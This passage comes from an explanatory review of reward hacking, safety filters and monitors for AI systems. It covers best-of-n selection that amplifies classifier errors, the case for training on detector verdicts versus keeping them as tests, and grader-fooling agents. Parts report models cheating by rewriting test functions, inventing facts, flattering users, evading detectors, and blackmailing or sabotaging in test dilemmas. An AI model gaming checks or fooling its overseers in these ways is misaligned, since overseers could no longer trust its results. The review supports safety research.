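| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min had a better worst case than the chi-squared method in every test, but some of the improvement came from more thorough training of the network that estimates the divergence. With the same training, the chi-squared method's worst case in the tomato test was −1.09, better than max-min's.

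Max-min's gain in true reward over the base policy was 25% to 35% smaller than the older method's in the traffic, tomato and language-model tests, but max-min did better in the other two. This comparison favours the older method because Liu and colleagues chose its penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not know. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models reached only 16.12.

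The base policy scores 0 on the worst-case measure, so keeping it unchanged would have beaten every policy in the table. Max-min raised the true reward in all five tests, but its guarantee did not rule out a large loss in any of them. The set of rewards probably includes many that nobody would hold.

The results also depend heavily on r. In the traffic test, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a higher true reward than the base policy. They chose 0.3, the value with the best worst case, without using the true reward.

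### Discounting by disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a measure of disagreement. With the paper's settings, the adjusted value is

average value / (1 + σ_m + σ_h),

where σ_m is the standard deviation among five learned estimates of the action's value, and σ_h is the standard deviation among three simulated annotators' scores. A value of 8 with a total spread of 3 becomes 2.

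The main tests use grids where reaching the goal earns 10 points and each step subtracts 0.1. Trap squares give 4 points of proxy reward each time the agent visits them, although the designer wants the agent to avoid them. On a 10 × 10 grid, a standard learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the discounting agent visited them 274 times. On a smaller grid, measuring both kinds of disagreement without using them to discount values reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5 per episode. Discounting by σ_h alone reduced them to 9, by σ_m alone to 4, and by both to about 0.

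The discounting agent lost goal reward as well as the trap reward. Its average proxy reward on the 10 × 10 grid was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard agent. Reaching the goal earns about 8 by the shortest route and 2 at the last permitted step, so an average of 1.23 means the agent must often have failed to reach it. Training also took two to three times the computing resources, and Singha warns that discounting may suppress useful exploration.

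The test made the traps unusually easy to detect. One simulated annotator's scores were five times as noisy at traps as elsewhere, so disagreement between annotators revealed where the traps were. Real annotators might all score a trap highly, and disagreement would then fail to reveal it.

The formula also raises uncertain values when they are negative. An action worth −4 with a total spread of 3 gets an adjusted value of −1, so the agent chooses it over one that is certainly worth −2. Subtracting a penalty from the value avoids this.

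Singha also ran tests with simulated walking robots. In one, standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110. Singha treats the higher returns as exploits because a separate policy, trained to move smoothly, averaged 108. This comparison does not show whether discounting also prevented some legitimate improvements.

### Errors that every scorer shares

Disagreement reveals only errors that the scorers do not share. Suppose each scorer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two scorers have correlation ρ. Averaging K scorers leaves an error variance of

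σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ),

while the expected variance among their scores is only σ² × (1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, averaging five scorers removes just 8% of the error variance, and their disagreement reflects only a tenth of it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for training. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the goal, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best for the biased reward.

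Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in every ensemble they tried. Models tuned for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

A feature that no scorer measures has the same effect. If five exam boards each set a maths paper, all five may give high marks to a school that has dropped music. Their agreement is no evidence that the school is good overall. Finding the problem would take a music inspection rather than a sixth maths paper.

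A variant of max-min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This excludes many implausible rewards, but the variant's guarantees can fail if a feature is missing. With only the proxy's features, its policies were guaranteed to beat the base policy by at least 0.20 standard deviations in the traffic test and 0.65 in the pandemic test. When Liu and colleagues recalculated these gains with the true reward's features, which include commuting time and the political cost of lockdowns, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

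## Using a learned classifier as a filter

The methods so far combine everything people want into one score, but developers of AI systems often check safety separately. The system generates n candidates, a learned classifier rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining candidate with the highest reward-model score. If the classifier rejects every candidate, the system abstains, for example by giving a standard refusal.

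The classifier from the first section passes 2% of bad items. If a tenth of the candidates are bad, 0.2% of candidates are both bad and accepted, so a random accepted candidate is almost always good. But the system picks the accepted candidate with the highest reward score. If the bad candidates that pass also score highest, the system returns a bad candidate whenever at least one passes. The chance of this is 18% with 100 candidates and 86% with 1,000, even though the classifier's error rates are the same in both cases.

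A harmful reply that passes the filter can easily score highly too. For example, a reply that hides detailed instructions for something harmful in a story might pass because it is a story and score highly because it is detailed.

### How selection amplifies false acceptances

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) divides this failure into two stages. *Contamination* happens when the filter wrongly accepts unsafe items. *Amplification* happens when choosing the accepted item with the highest reward makes the choice of an unsafe item more likely than a random draw from the accepted set would.

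For a given prompt and any score t, let

S(t) = the chance that one draw is accepted, safe and scores above t,

U(t) = the chance that one draw is accepted, unsafe and scores above t.

With n independent draws, the probability of returning an unsafe item is at least

(1 − S(t))ⁿ − (1 − S(t) − U(t))ⁿ

and at most

1 − (1 − U(t))ⁿ + (1 − S(t) − U(t))ⁿ.

The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted item scores above t while no safe one does, in which case an unsafe item must win. The upper bound is one minus the probability that at least one safe accepted item scores above t while no unsafe one does. Both bounds hold for every t, so one can use whichever t gives the tightest bound.

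Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe items that the filter accepts and that score higher than any safe accepted item can. If t is the highest score a safe accepted item can reach, then S(t) is 0 and U(t) is 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The system therefore returns an unsafe item at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and at least 99% of the time with 500.

Unsafe outputs can still get through the filter when the classifier is very accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with one safe and one unsafe output. The unsafe output has probability ε, barely passes the filter, and gets a slightly higher score from the reward model than the safe one. As ε shrinks, the average errors of both the classifier and the reward model go to zero. But if the system samples about 3/ε candidates and returns the highest-scoring one that passes the filter, it returns the unsafe output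 95% of the time.

An unsafe choice becomes certain as n grows if there is a sequence of scores tₙ for which

n × S(tₙ) → 0 and n × U(tₙ) → ∞.

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe accepted candidates that score above tₙ, so the condition means that, in a large enough sample, some unsafe candidate will almost certainly reach a score that no safe one does. This can happen even without a power law. It happens with normally distributed errors if the reward model's errors are more widely spread on unsafe accepted items than on safe ones and the true rewards have a limited range. If the two groups' scores have the same distribution, the risk stays at the level of contamination however large n is.

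Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. Each candidate has a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, with a true reward of 0.8, and a 1% chance of being unsafe and accepted, with a true reward of 0.2. The filter rejects the other 60%. The reward model adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. A random accepted candidate is unsafe 2.5% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the bounds above put the risk between 57% and 76%, and with 8,192 the simulated risk was 99.96%. When the noise was 0.2 for both groups, the risk fell to zero by 32 candidates, because the safe candidates' higher true reward gave them the top scores.

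### Staying close to the accepted set

A designer can limit amplification by restricting how far selection departs from a random choice among the accepted items. Let κ be the share of accepted items that are unsafe, and let C be the coverage coefficient, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence from that random choice. Then

| P(unsafe) − κ | ≤ √( (C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ) ).

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the section on staying close to known behaviour, applied to a quantity that is 1 for unsafe items and 0 for safe ones. If κ is 1% and C is 2, selection can add at most about 10 percentage points, so the risk is at most about 11%, however many candidates the system draws. Taking the best of 100 accepted items gives a C of about 50, which raises the bound to 71%.

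The bound limits how far selection can raise the risk above κ, but reducing κ itself requires a better filter. Even a random choice from the accepted set, with C = 1, returns an unsafe item with probability κ. The inequality also limits how far selection can lower the risk, so a rule that stays close to the distribution of accepted items cannot bring the risk far below κ, even if the reward model ranks safe items higher.

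Wachi and colleagues show that κ is at most the average squared error of the classifier's safety score, divided by b² × q, where b is the pass mark on a scale from 0 to 1 and q is the share of candidates that pass. With a squared error of 0.01 and a pass mark of 0.95, κ is at most 1.3% if 83% of candidates pass, but could be as high as 22% if only 5% pass. A filter that works well on ordinary requests can therefore leave a set with a large share of unsafe replies when most candidates for a prompt are unsafe.

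Their selection method caps extreme reward scores, then applies the pessimistic sampling of Huang and colleagues to the accepted candidates. In the simulation above, it kept the risk between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n. The theorem guaranteed only a risk below 34%, so its bound can be very loose.

### Tests with language models and robots

Wachi and colleagues then tested real filters on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, generated 256 replies to each prompt. The main filter, Llama Guard 3, accepted a reply if it estimated at least a 95% probability that the reply was safe. They used labels from another classifier, part of the HarmBench safety benchmark, as ground truth.

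The table shows how often the returned reply was unsafe, excluding abstentions. The last two columns split the result for 256 candidates into cases where every accepted reply was unsafe and cases where an unsafe reply outscored a safe one.

| Filter, reward model and selection | 1 candidate | 256 candidates | No safe alternative | Outscored a safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver, top reward | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
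| Llama Guard, Skywork, top reward | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork, pessimistic | 9.1% | 8.7% | – | – |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver, top reward | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

More candidates made it more likely that the accepted set contained a safe reply. With the Beaver reward model, this benefit was smaller than the harm from unsafe replies getting the highest reward. With the same filter and replies, the Skywork reward model gave its highest scores mostly to safe replies, so the risk fell as the number of candidates grew.

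With Skywork, pessimistic selection did worse than choosing the reply with the highest reward, because it relied less on a ranking that happened to favour safety. With Beaver, it stayed closer to the rate for a random accepted reply. It therefore limits the risk for a designer who does not know whether their reward model's ranking favours safety.

The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% falls far short of the near certainty in the simulation, and the rise with ShieldGemma is only about two standard errors. The labels came from a classifier that also makes errors, so some replies counted as unsafe may have been harmless. The candidates were also independent of one another. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a search that uses earlier scores to guide later candidates would amplify errors more, but they did not test this.

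Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found a similar effect with simulated robots. At each step, a model proposed short candidate sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted their results. The researchers added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, kept only the candidates that looked safe, and chose the one that made the most progress. The number of decisions that selected an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Part of this rise may be because the count excludes decisions where no candidate looked safe, which become rarer as the number of candidates increases.

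An imperfect check can still be better than none. In other runs, which traded safety against progress instead of filtering, robots broke a safety rule in 10.3% of episodes with one candidate and 9.1% with 75. With an accurate simulator, the rate fell to 4.5% with 75 candidates, so the simulator's errors eliminated most of the possible improvement. Soft best-of-n, which does not always pick the highest-scoring candidate, recovered some of that improvement, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

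### Checking the items that win

As with the job applicants earlier, testing the top scorers reveals more than testing random candidates. A designer should run the whole system with the intended number of candidates and have people label the winners. Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate. A random sample of 200 candidates would include about 2 of them, while 200 winners, each chosen from a separate sample of 100, would include about 127. If people label 300 winners and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe winners is probably below 1%.

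In drug discovery, scoring errors can concentrate among the top-ranked molecules. Chemists use docking programs to score how well each molecule in a virtual library would fit a protein, then make and test the highest scorers. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports a screen of 1.3 billion molecules in which over 98% of the top 100 had the wrong chemical form, which gave them falsely good scores. Such errors almost disappeared below the top 100,000. The usual tests before a screen had missed these errors because they are rare.

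Lyu and colleagues explain the effect with a simple calculation. If one molecule in 100,000 has a falsely excellent score, a library of a million contains 10 of them, which take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill the top 100. In simulations with large libraries, choosing 20 molecules from each of five rank ranges, from the top 100 down to the top million, reduced the share of false hits from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Including lower-ranked molecules sacrifices little when many of them are about equally likely to work.

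Larger libraries can still be worthwhile. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* found that a screen of 1.7 billion molecules had twice the success rate of a screen of 99 million against the same kind of enzyme.

The same check can determine how strongly to select. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a way of choosing recorded behaviour for an agent to imitate. The method keeps the half with the highest rewards only if a statistical test first certifies the filtered set as safe enough.

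### Setting the threshold and abstaining

The right pass mark depends on how many candidates the system will draw. For any score t, Wachi and colleagues' results imply that the risk is at most

n × U(t) + exp(−n × S(t)).

Suppose the system draws 100 candidates, and 5% of draws are safe, accepted and above t. The second term is then 0.7%. The total stays below 2% only if the filter lets through at most about 1.3 unsafe items above t per 10,000 draws. A classifier with a 2% false acceptance rate might let through far more. Raising the pass mark helps only if the classifier gives the unsafe items it accepts lower safety scores than most good items.

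A stricter pass mark also rejects more good items, which matters most when there are few candidates. If half the candidates are good and the filter passes a fifth of the good ones, the chance of getting at least one accepted good item is 10% with one attempt and 88% with 20. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found this pattern with AI agents that repair software. With a single attempt, a filter reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead. It worked best to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

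Retrying until an answer passes the filter is risky even without a reward model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false acceptances limit the accuracy of this method, however much compute is used. If a model cannot solve a task and the filter passes 5% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is 40% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. When wrong answers were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10. A system should therefore abstain after a fixed number of failures.

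A system that selects among candidates can also check the winner once more and abstain if it looks unsafe. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to robot actions, setting the pass mark from labelled winners rather than random candidates. It used the loosest pass mark that kept the number of unsafe labelled actions that passed within a limit. With 375 labelled decisions and a target of 5%, that limit was 17. The share of executed actions that were unsafe fell from 8.6% to 3.1%, and the robot still acted on 80% of decisions.

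Singh and colleagues describe the 5% as a limit on the share of executed actions that are unsafe, but their formula divides unsafe actions by all decisions, including abstentions. If the robot acts on 80% of decisions, that limit allows up to 6.25% of its actions to be unsafe. In practice, the unsafe share of executed actions stayed within 5% in 86% of random splits of the data. A pass mark tuned on separate data, with no formal guarantee, did almost as well, with 3.4% of actions unsafe.

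The formal guarantee also assumes that future decisions resemble the labelled ones, so it no longer holds if the designer changes the number of candidates or if someone starts choosing inputs to get past the check. Changing the model that generates candidates has a similar effect. On one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, passed the fixed tests, compared with 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

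The acceptable abstention rate depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a stricter pass mark reduces the unsafe share of returned answers from 2% to 1% but increases abstentions from 5% to 15%. The stricter mark prevents about one unsafe answer per 100 requests and withholds about nine good ones. This is clearly worthwhile if the unsafe answers could help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they are merely rude.

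### Adding a second filter

If two filters each pass 2% of unsafe items and their errors are independent, only 0.04% pass both. If the second filter passes half of the unsafe items that the first one passed, 1% pass both. A designer therefore needs to test the second filter on unsafe items that the first one passed, especially those with high reward scores. Requiring approval from both filters never adds unsafe items to the accepted set, but it can raise their share of that set if the second filter rejects a larger fraction of the safe items it receives than of the unsafe ones.

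A second check with different weaknesses worked well in drug screening. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes a study by Shoichet and collaborators, who used a second method to flag suspicious molecules among 128 with very high docking scores, then tested all 128 in the laboratory. None of the 39 flagged molecules was active, compared with 51 of the other 89, so rejecting the flagged molecules would have raised the success rate from 40% to 57%. In earlier screens of nine proteins, however, the method had wrongly flagged one potent molecule for each of three proteins.

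Language models tend to share more of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the previous section's formula for averaging scorers, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. People disagree on many of the items, so the correlation might differ for clear-cut safety judgements.

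Iyengar gives a condition for when extra judges improve a majority vote. Adding judges raises the share of accepted answers that are right only if it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a smaller factor than the rate for right ones. On school competition maths problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one vote to a majority of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra votes did not help. On difficult science questions, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 candidates it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

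Choosing models for their diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels chosen this way with equally capable panels on ten benchmarks. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten, but on a broad test of academic knowledge the number fell only from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. On that test, the diverse panels also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more unanswered.

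## Training on a classifier's verdict or keeping it for checking

A classifier used as a filter blocks bad outputs but leaves the model that produces them unchanged. A developer could instead train the model on the classifier's verdicts, so that it produces fewer bad outputs. But the classifier then becomes a poor way to check whether the training worked.

### Four uses of a classifier

Suppose a company has a classifier that detects when a coding assistant cheats, for example by altering the tests its code has to pass. The table lists four uses for the classifier, starting with the one that puts the most optimisation pressure on its errors.

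| Use | What follows a bad verdict | Pressure on the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Training makes similar outputs rarer | Very high, since one run can use 100,000 verdicts |
| Filter | The system returns another candidate or abstains | Moderate, since choosing from n candidates makes an output at most n times as common |
| Alarm | A person investigates | Low, if people repair the cause |
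| Independent test | The company does not release the model | Very low, if the company runs the test only once |

A training signal changes the model, and optimising against a fixed detector can teach the model to misbehave in ways the detector misses.

When the classifier raises an alarm, developers investigate and find out whether its verdict was right. If they find that a programming exercise has a test that is easy to cheat, they can repair the exercise, which removes the cause without rewarding the model for outputs that pass the classifier. But if they keep adjusting the model until the alarm stops, they are training on the verdict by hand.

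*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) supports this order. It argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit the model supervising it when that model supplies its training signal, and less likely when the system's training goal has little to do with the supervisor's output. Exploitation also becomes more likely once a system understands its own situation, so even an independent test could fail if the system can tell it is being tested.

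Investigating alarms can take a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and the classifier flags 98 of these along with 5% of the good ones. Then only about 2% of the 5,093 alarms are genuine. Investigating them teaches the company about its false alarms, but not about the two bad outputs the classifier missed. Finding those requires a deliberate search of the unflagged outputs.

### Why a pass loses its value as evidence

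Suppose 80% of the systems that a company trains are sound and 20% have a hidden fault. A test based on the classifier passes 95% of the sound systems and 10% of the faulty ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is sound once it has passed:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | faulty).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much evidence a pass provides. Here it is 9.5, so a pass raises the odds that a system is sound from 4:1 to 38:1, and 97% of the systems that pass are sound.

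Now suppose the company trains each system on the test's verdict. Training fixes some of the faulty systems, but others learn to pass the test without losing the fault.

| Training on the verdict | Systems that are sound | Sound systems that pass | Faulty systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Passing systems that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 97% |
| Some | 85% | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 92% |
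| Until every system passes | 90% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 90% |

In the last row, training has corrected half of the faulty systems. But corrected systems and those whose faults this test can no longer detect are both certain to pass, so the company can't use the result to tell them apart.

The best row depends on what the company can do with a system that fails. If it has to release every system it trains, it should train on the verdict, because this halves the number of faulty systems. If it can discard the 22% of systems that fail a test not used in training, it should keep the test for checking. Training on the verdict would have to correct 87% of the faulty systems, instead of half, to reach the same 97%.

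### Testing only at the end

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a more extreme example, in which a developer has a list of training ideas and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model could pass after a tiny change to the model's parameters. Training models to pass the test would therefore probably leave the chance of getting an aligned one at about 10%.

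The developer could instead run the test only after training, discard any model that fails, and try another idea at random. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned. Retrying does not weaken the test, because the developer is drawing at random from all the models that would pass.

The essay compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so passers-by who speak no French look up the translation. A correct translation is good evidence that someone speaks French in the first case, but almost worthless as evidence in the second.

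The drawback of checking models only at the end of training is that, in this example, only 18% pass, so the developer needs 5.6 complete training runs on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run, which would bring the total to about $56 billion.

The reply also objects that training on a test can change how many models are aligned, as well as how many pass. For each way of training, a developer should multiply the odds of producing an aligned model by the likelihood ratio the test still has afterwards, then compare the results. Training on the test lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may raise the odds by more. In the essay's example, training on the test would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to be the better choice. Such a large increase would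 be surprising if misaligned models can pass after a tiny change, but it is more plausible if the test is hard to pass without fixing the fault.

### What a separate test adds

A company can also train on one test and keep another in reserve. Suppose it has trained on the first test until every system passes and 90% are sound, as in the last row of the table. The reserved test passes 95% of sound systems. How much it helps depends on how many of the remaining faulty systems it passes:

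| Remaining faulty systems that pass the reserved test | Passing systems that are sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 94.5% |
| 100% | 89.5% |

If the two tests have independent errors, this does better than keeping a single test in reserve, which gave 97%. Keeping both in reserve would give 99.7%, but only 72% of systems would pass, compared with 87%. If the tests share all their errors, the reserved test is useless.

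Anthropic's training of its Claude models shows why a separate test matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using fictional dilemmas in which Claude, working as an agent, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas, used a language model to select responses in which Claude behaved well, and trained on about 10,000 of those responses. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When they prompted Claude to explain its ethical reasons in the training responses, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

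None of this improved results in separate automated audits for a wider range of misbehaviour. The 1% figure accurately measured behaviour in that kind of dilemma but was a poor guide to behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Training on another dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them, produced about the same score on the dilemma test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It also improved the audit results. Because this training was not designed around the test, a good score was better evidence of a general improvement.

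Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The audits have limits too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls evaluations of this type "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and does not test whether the measured improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

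### How a reserved test wears out

The calculation for retrying assumed that the attempts were independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that in practice the same people tend to produce all the ideas, so one failure is evidence against the others. For an extreme example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a company's method always produces sound systems and a 20% chance that it always produces faulty ones. The test has the same error rates as before, and its errors are independent across attempts. A system that passes on the first attempt has a 97% chance of being sound. That chance falls to 68% if one earlier attempt failed and to 10% if two did. A company that reports only the pass therefore gives a very misleading picture.

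A test also becomes less reliable when developers use its results to decide what to change. Suppose a test always uses the same randomly chosen items, and a faulty system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck if its developers have never seen any results. After five pass-or-fail results, developers who react to each one could have arrived at any of 32 different systems, so the final system has at most a 3.2% chance of passing by luck. Ten results allow 1,024 different systems, which puts the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. Detailed scores for each item give developers more to react to and can make the test unreliable sooner.

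This is a worst case. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* notes that machine-learning researchers routinely reuse their validation data, and that this causes far less trouble in practice than training on it. But using new items only solves the problem of errors due to chance. A classifier that consistently misses one kind of fault will miss it in the new items too.

### Penalising exploits during training

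In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured what happens when a detector supplies part of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but the model could also get full marks by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a detector, cheating became widespread in all ten training runs. In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier report on this setup, the trained model cheated 79% of the time.

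The researchers tried two kinds of detector, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) and a much larger language model acting as a judge. In their basic form, both subtracted points from any answer they flagged. Most runs still ended in cheating, even though the detectors had seemed accurate before training.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by reversing a random share of the true labels. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy worked better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training, and one with 70% accuracy worked at least as well as the real ones. Training cannot exploit random errors, because every kind of cheating is equally likely to be penalised.

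A detector with 90% accuracy can be enough to make honesty score better than cheating. With a penalty of 3 points, cheating scores 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and is penalised by mistake 10% of the time, so it scores 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. Honesty scores better whenever the detector's accuracy is above 82.5%. But if a real detector has an average accuracy of 90% and always misses one kind of cheating, that kind scores the full 3.5.

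The experiment also tested whether other judges could serve as independent checks. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Three judges from other developers that were not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. With so few runs these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the judges shared most of the errors the model had learned to exploit. A better check would work differently, for instance by running each program on tests that the model cannot alter.

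### Screening and the size of the penalty

Developers can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Training then neither rewards nor punishes those answers, so the model is under less pressure to get past the detector. When the detector was a probe, screening prevented training from shifting the activations that the probe read, but the model still learned some exploits that the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit when the detector was a judge.

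Small penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger ones reduced it more, but under the heaviest penalty, which grew with the detector's score, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Making the problems easier also made cheating less likely to take over, since a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from it. Without a detector, cheating took over in all of the runs when the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, and in 60% of them when it could solve 49%.

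Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. A basic judge made no difference, but a more capable judge with a stricter threshold, combined with easier subjects, reduced the rate of invented answers by 86 percentage points and eliminated the problem. A probe reduced the rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to invent facts.

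In the other task, the model answered medical questions and earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. An improved judge reduced this agreement to the level of a model that never had this incentive, without reducing performance.

Training on a classifier's verdict can work well, but all these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers knew about and could measure exactly. A developer who relied on the detector alone would have seen few flagged answers both in the runs that worked and in many that failed.

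### Retraining the classifier on its mistakes

Adversarial training can make a classifier harder to exploit. People or programs search for bad items that the classifier passes, people label them, and the developer adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier. The search then starts again on the retrained classifier.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier to filter out story continuations that described someone getting injured. On ordinary stories, filtering with a strict threshold reduced the share of such continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Contractors then wrote examples that got past the classifier, and the researchers retrained it on them. Retraining raised the average time contractors needed to find an error from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a software tool that helped them. It did not worsen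 the classifier's performance on ordinary stories.

Doubling the time needed to find an error helps against people, since a contractor with the tool would find about 18 errors in an eight-hour day instead of 37. It offers much less protection in training. The programming runs of Wong and colleagues each produced about 100,000 answers, and it would be easy to run a search of that size for twice as long.

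The developer also doesn't know how many errors remain. Suppose a classifier misses 20 kinds of cheating, each round of searching has a 50% chance of uncovering any given kind, and retraining fixes every kind it uncovers. After three rounds, two or three kinds would remain on average, and an optimiser could exploit the classifier with just one. To measure progress, the developer should test the classifier on errors from a separate search, ideally by different people using different methods.

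Wong and colleagues tried a version of this with their probe. They retrained it on answers from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat, then repeated those runs with the new probe, and none ended in cheating. The new probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs that used the same problems in a different order. But in those seven runs, training shifted the activations the probe read about as much as it had with the original probe, so the protection might not have lasted. The method also requires several complete runs to go wrong first, which would be very expensive for a large model.

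If developers keep retraining the classifier and the model in turn, the two can end up sharing errors that the retraining doesn't remove. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as convergence on shared blind spots. It can happen because the new labels cover only the errors that someone noticed.

### Agents that aim for a high grade

So far, the process that exploited the classifier has been training or selection. A trained agent might also exploit one deliberately. Some alignment researchers argue that designers should never build an agent whose aim is to maximise a grader's output, whether the grader is a person, a network or a formula. Their argument has four premises:

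1. The agent chooses plans according to how highly the grader would score them, and has no other aim.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and nobody can build a grader that scores them all correctly. Some bad plans will therefore score higher than any good one.
3. A plan that fools the grader serves the agent's aim as well as a good plan with the same score. If it scores higher, the agent has a reason to look for it.
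4. A capable agent can work out how the grader judges plans, so it will find some of these errors, even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the agent.

The agent will therefore carry out plans that fool the grader. The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about the goal itself. The difference is like that between two head teachers who discover that the exam board's software gives full marks to blank answer sheets. The one who wants her pupils to be good at maths reports the fault, while the one who wants only high marks tells his pupils to write nothing.

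The argument is about what an agent aims for after training. It does not rule out using a grader during training, because an agent trained with grades need not end up wanting grades, just as a pupil who worked for marks may come to enjoy maths. It also does not apply to someone who thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds best, as long as they care about how the plan turns out.

Critics reply that the same problem arises when designers try to instil the right aim, because the examples and ratings they must use also contain errors. If designers mean to train an agent to value mathematical ability but tend to reward quick answers, it may come to value speed. It would then pursue speed without fooling any grader, but the designers would face the same result, since the agent would find plans that are good by its standard and bad by theirs.

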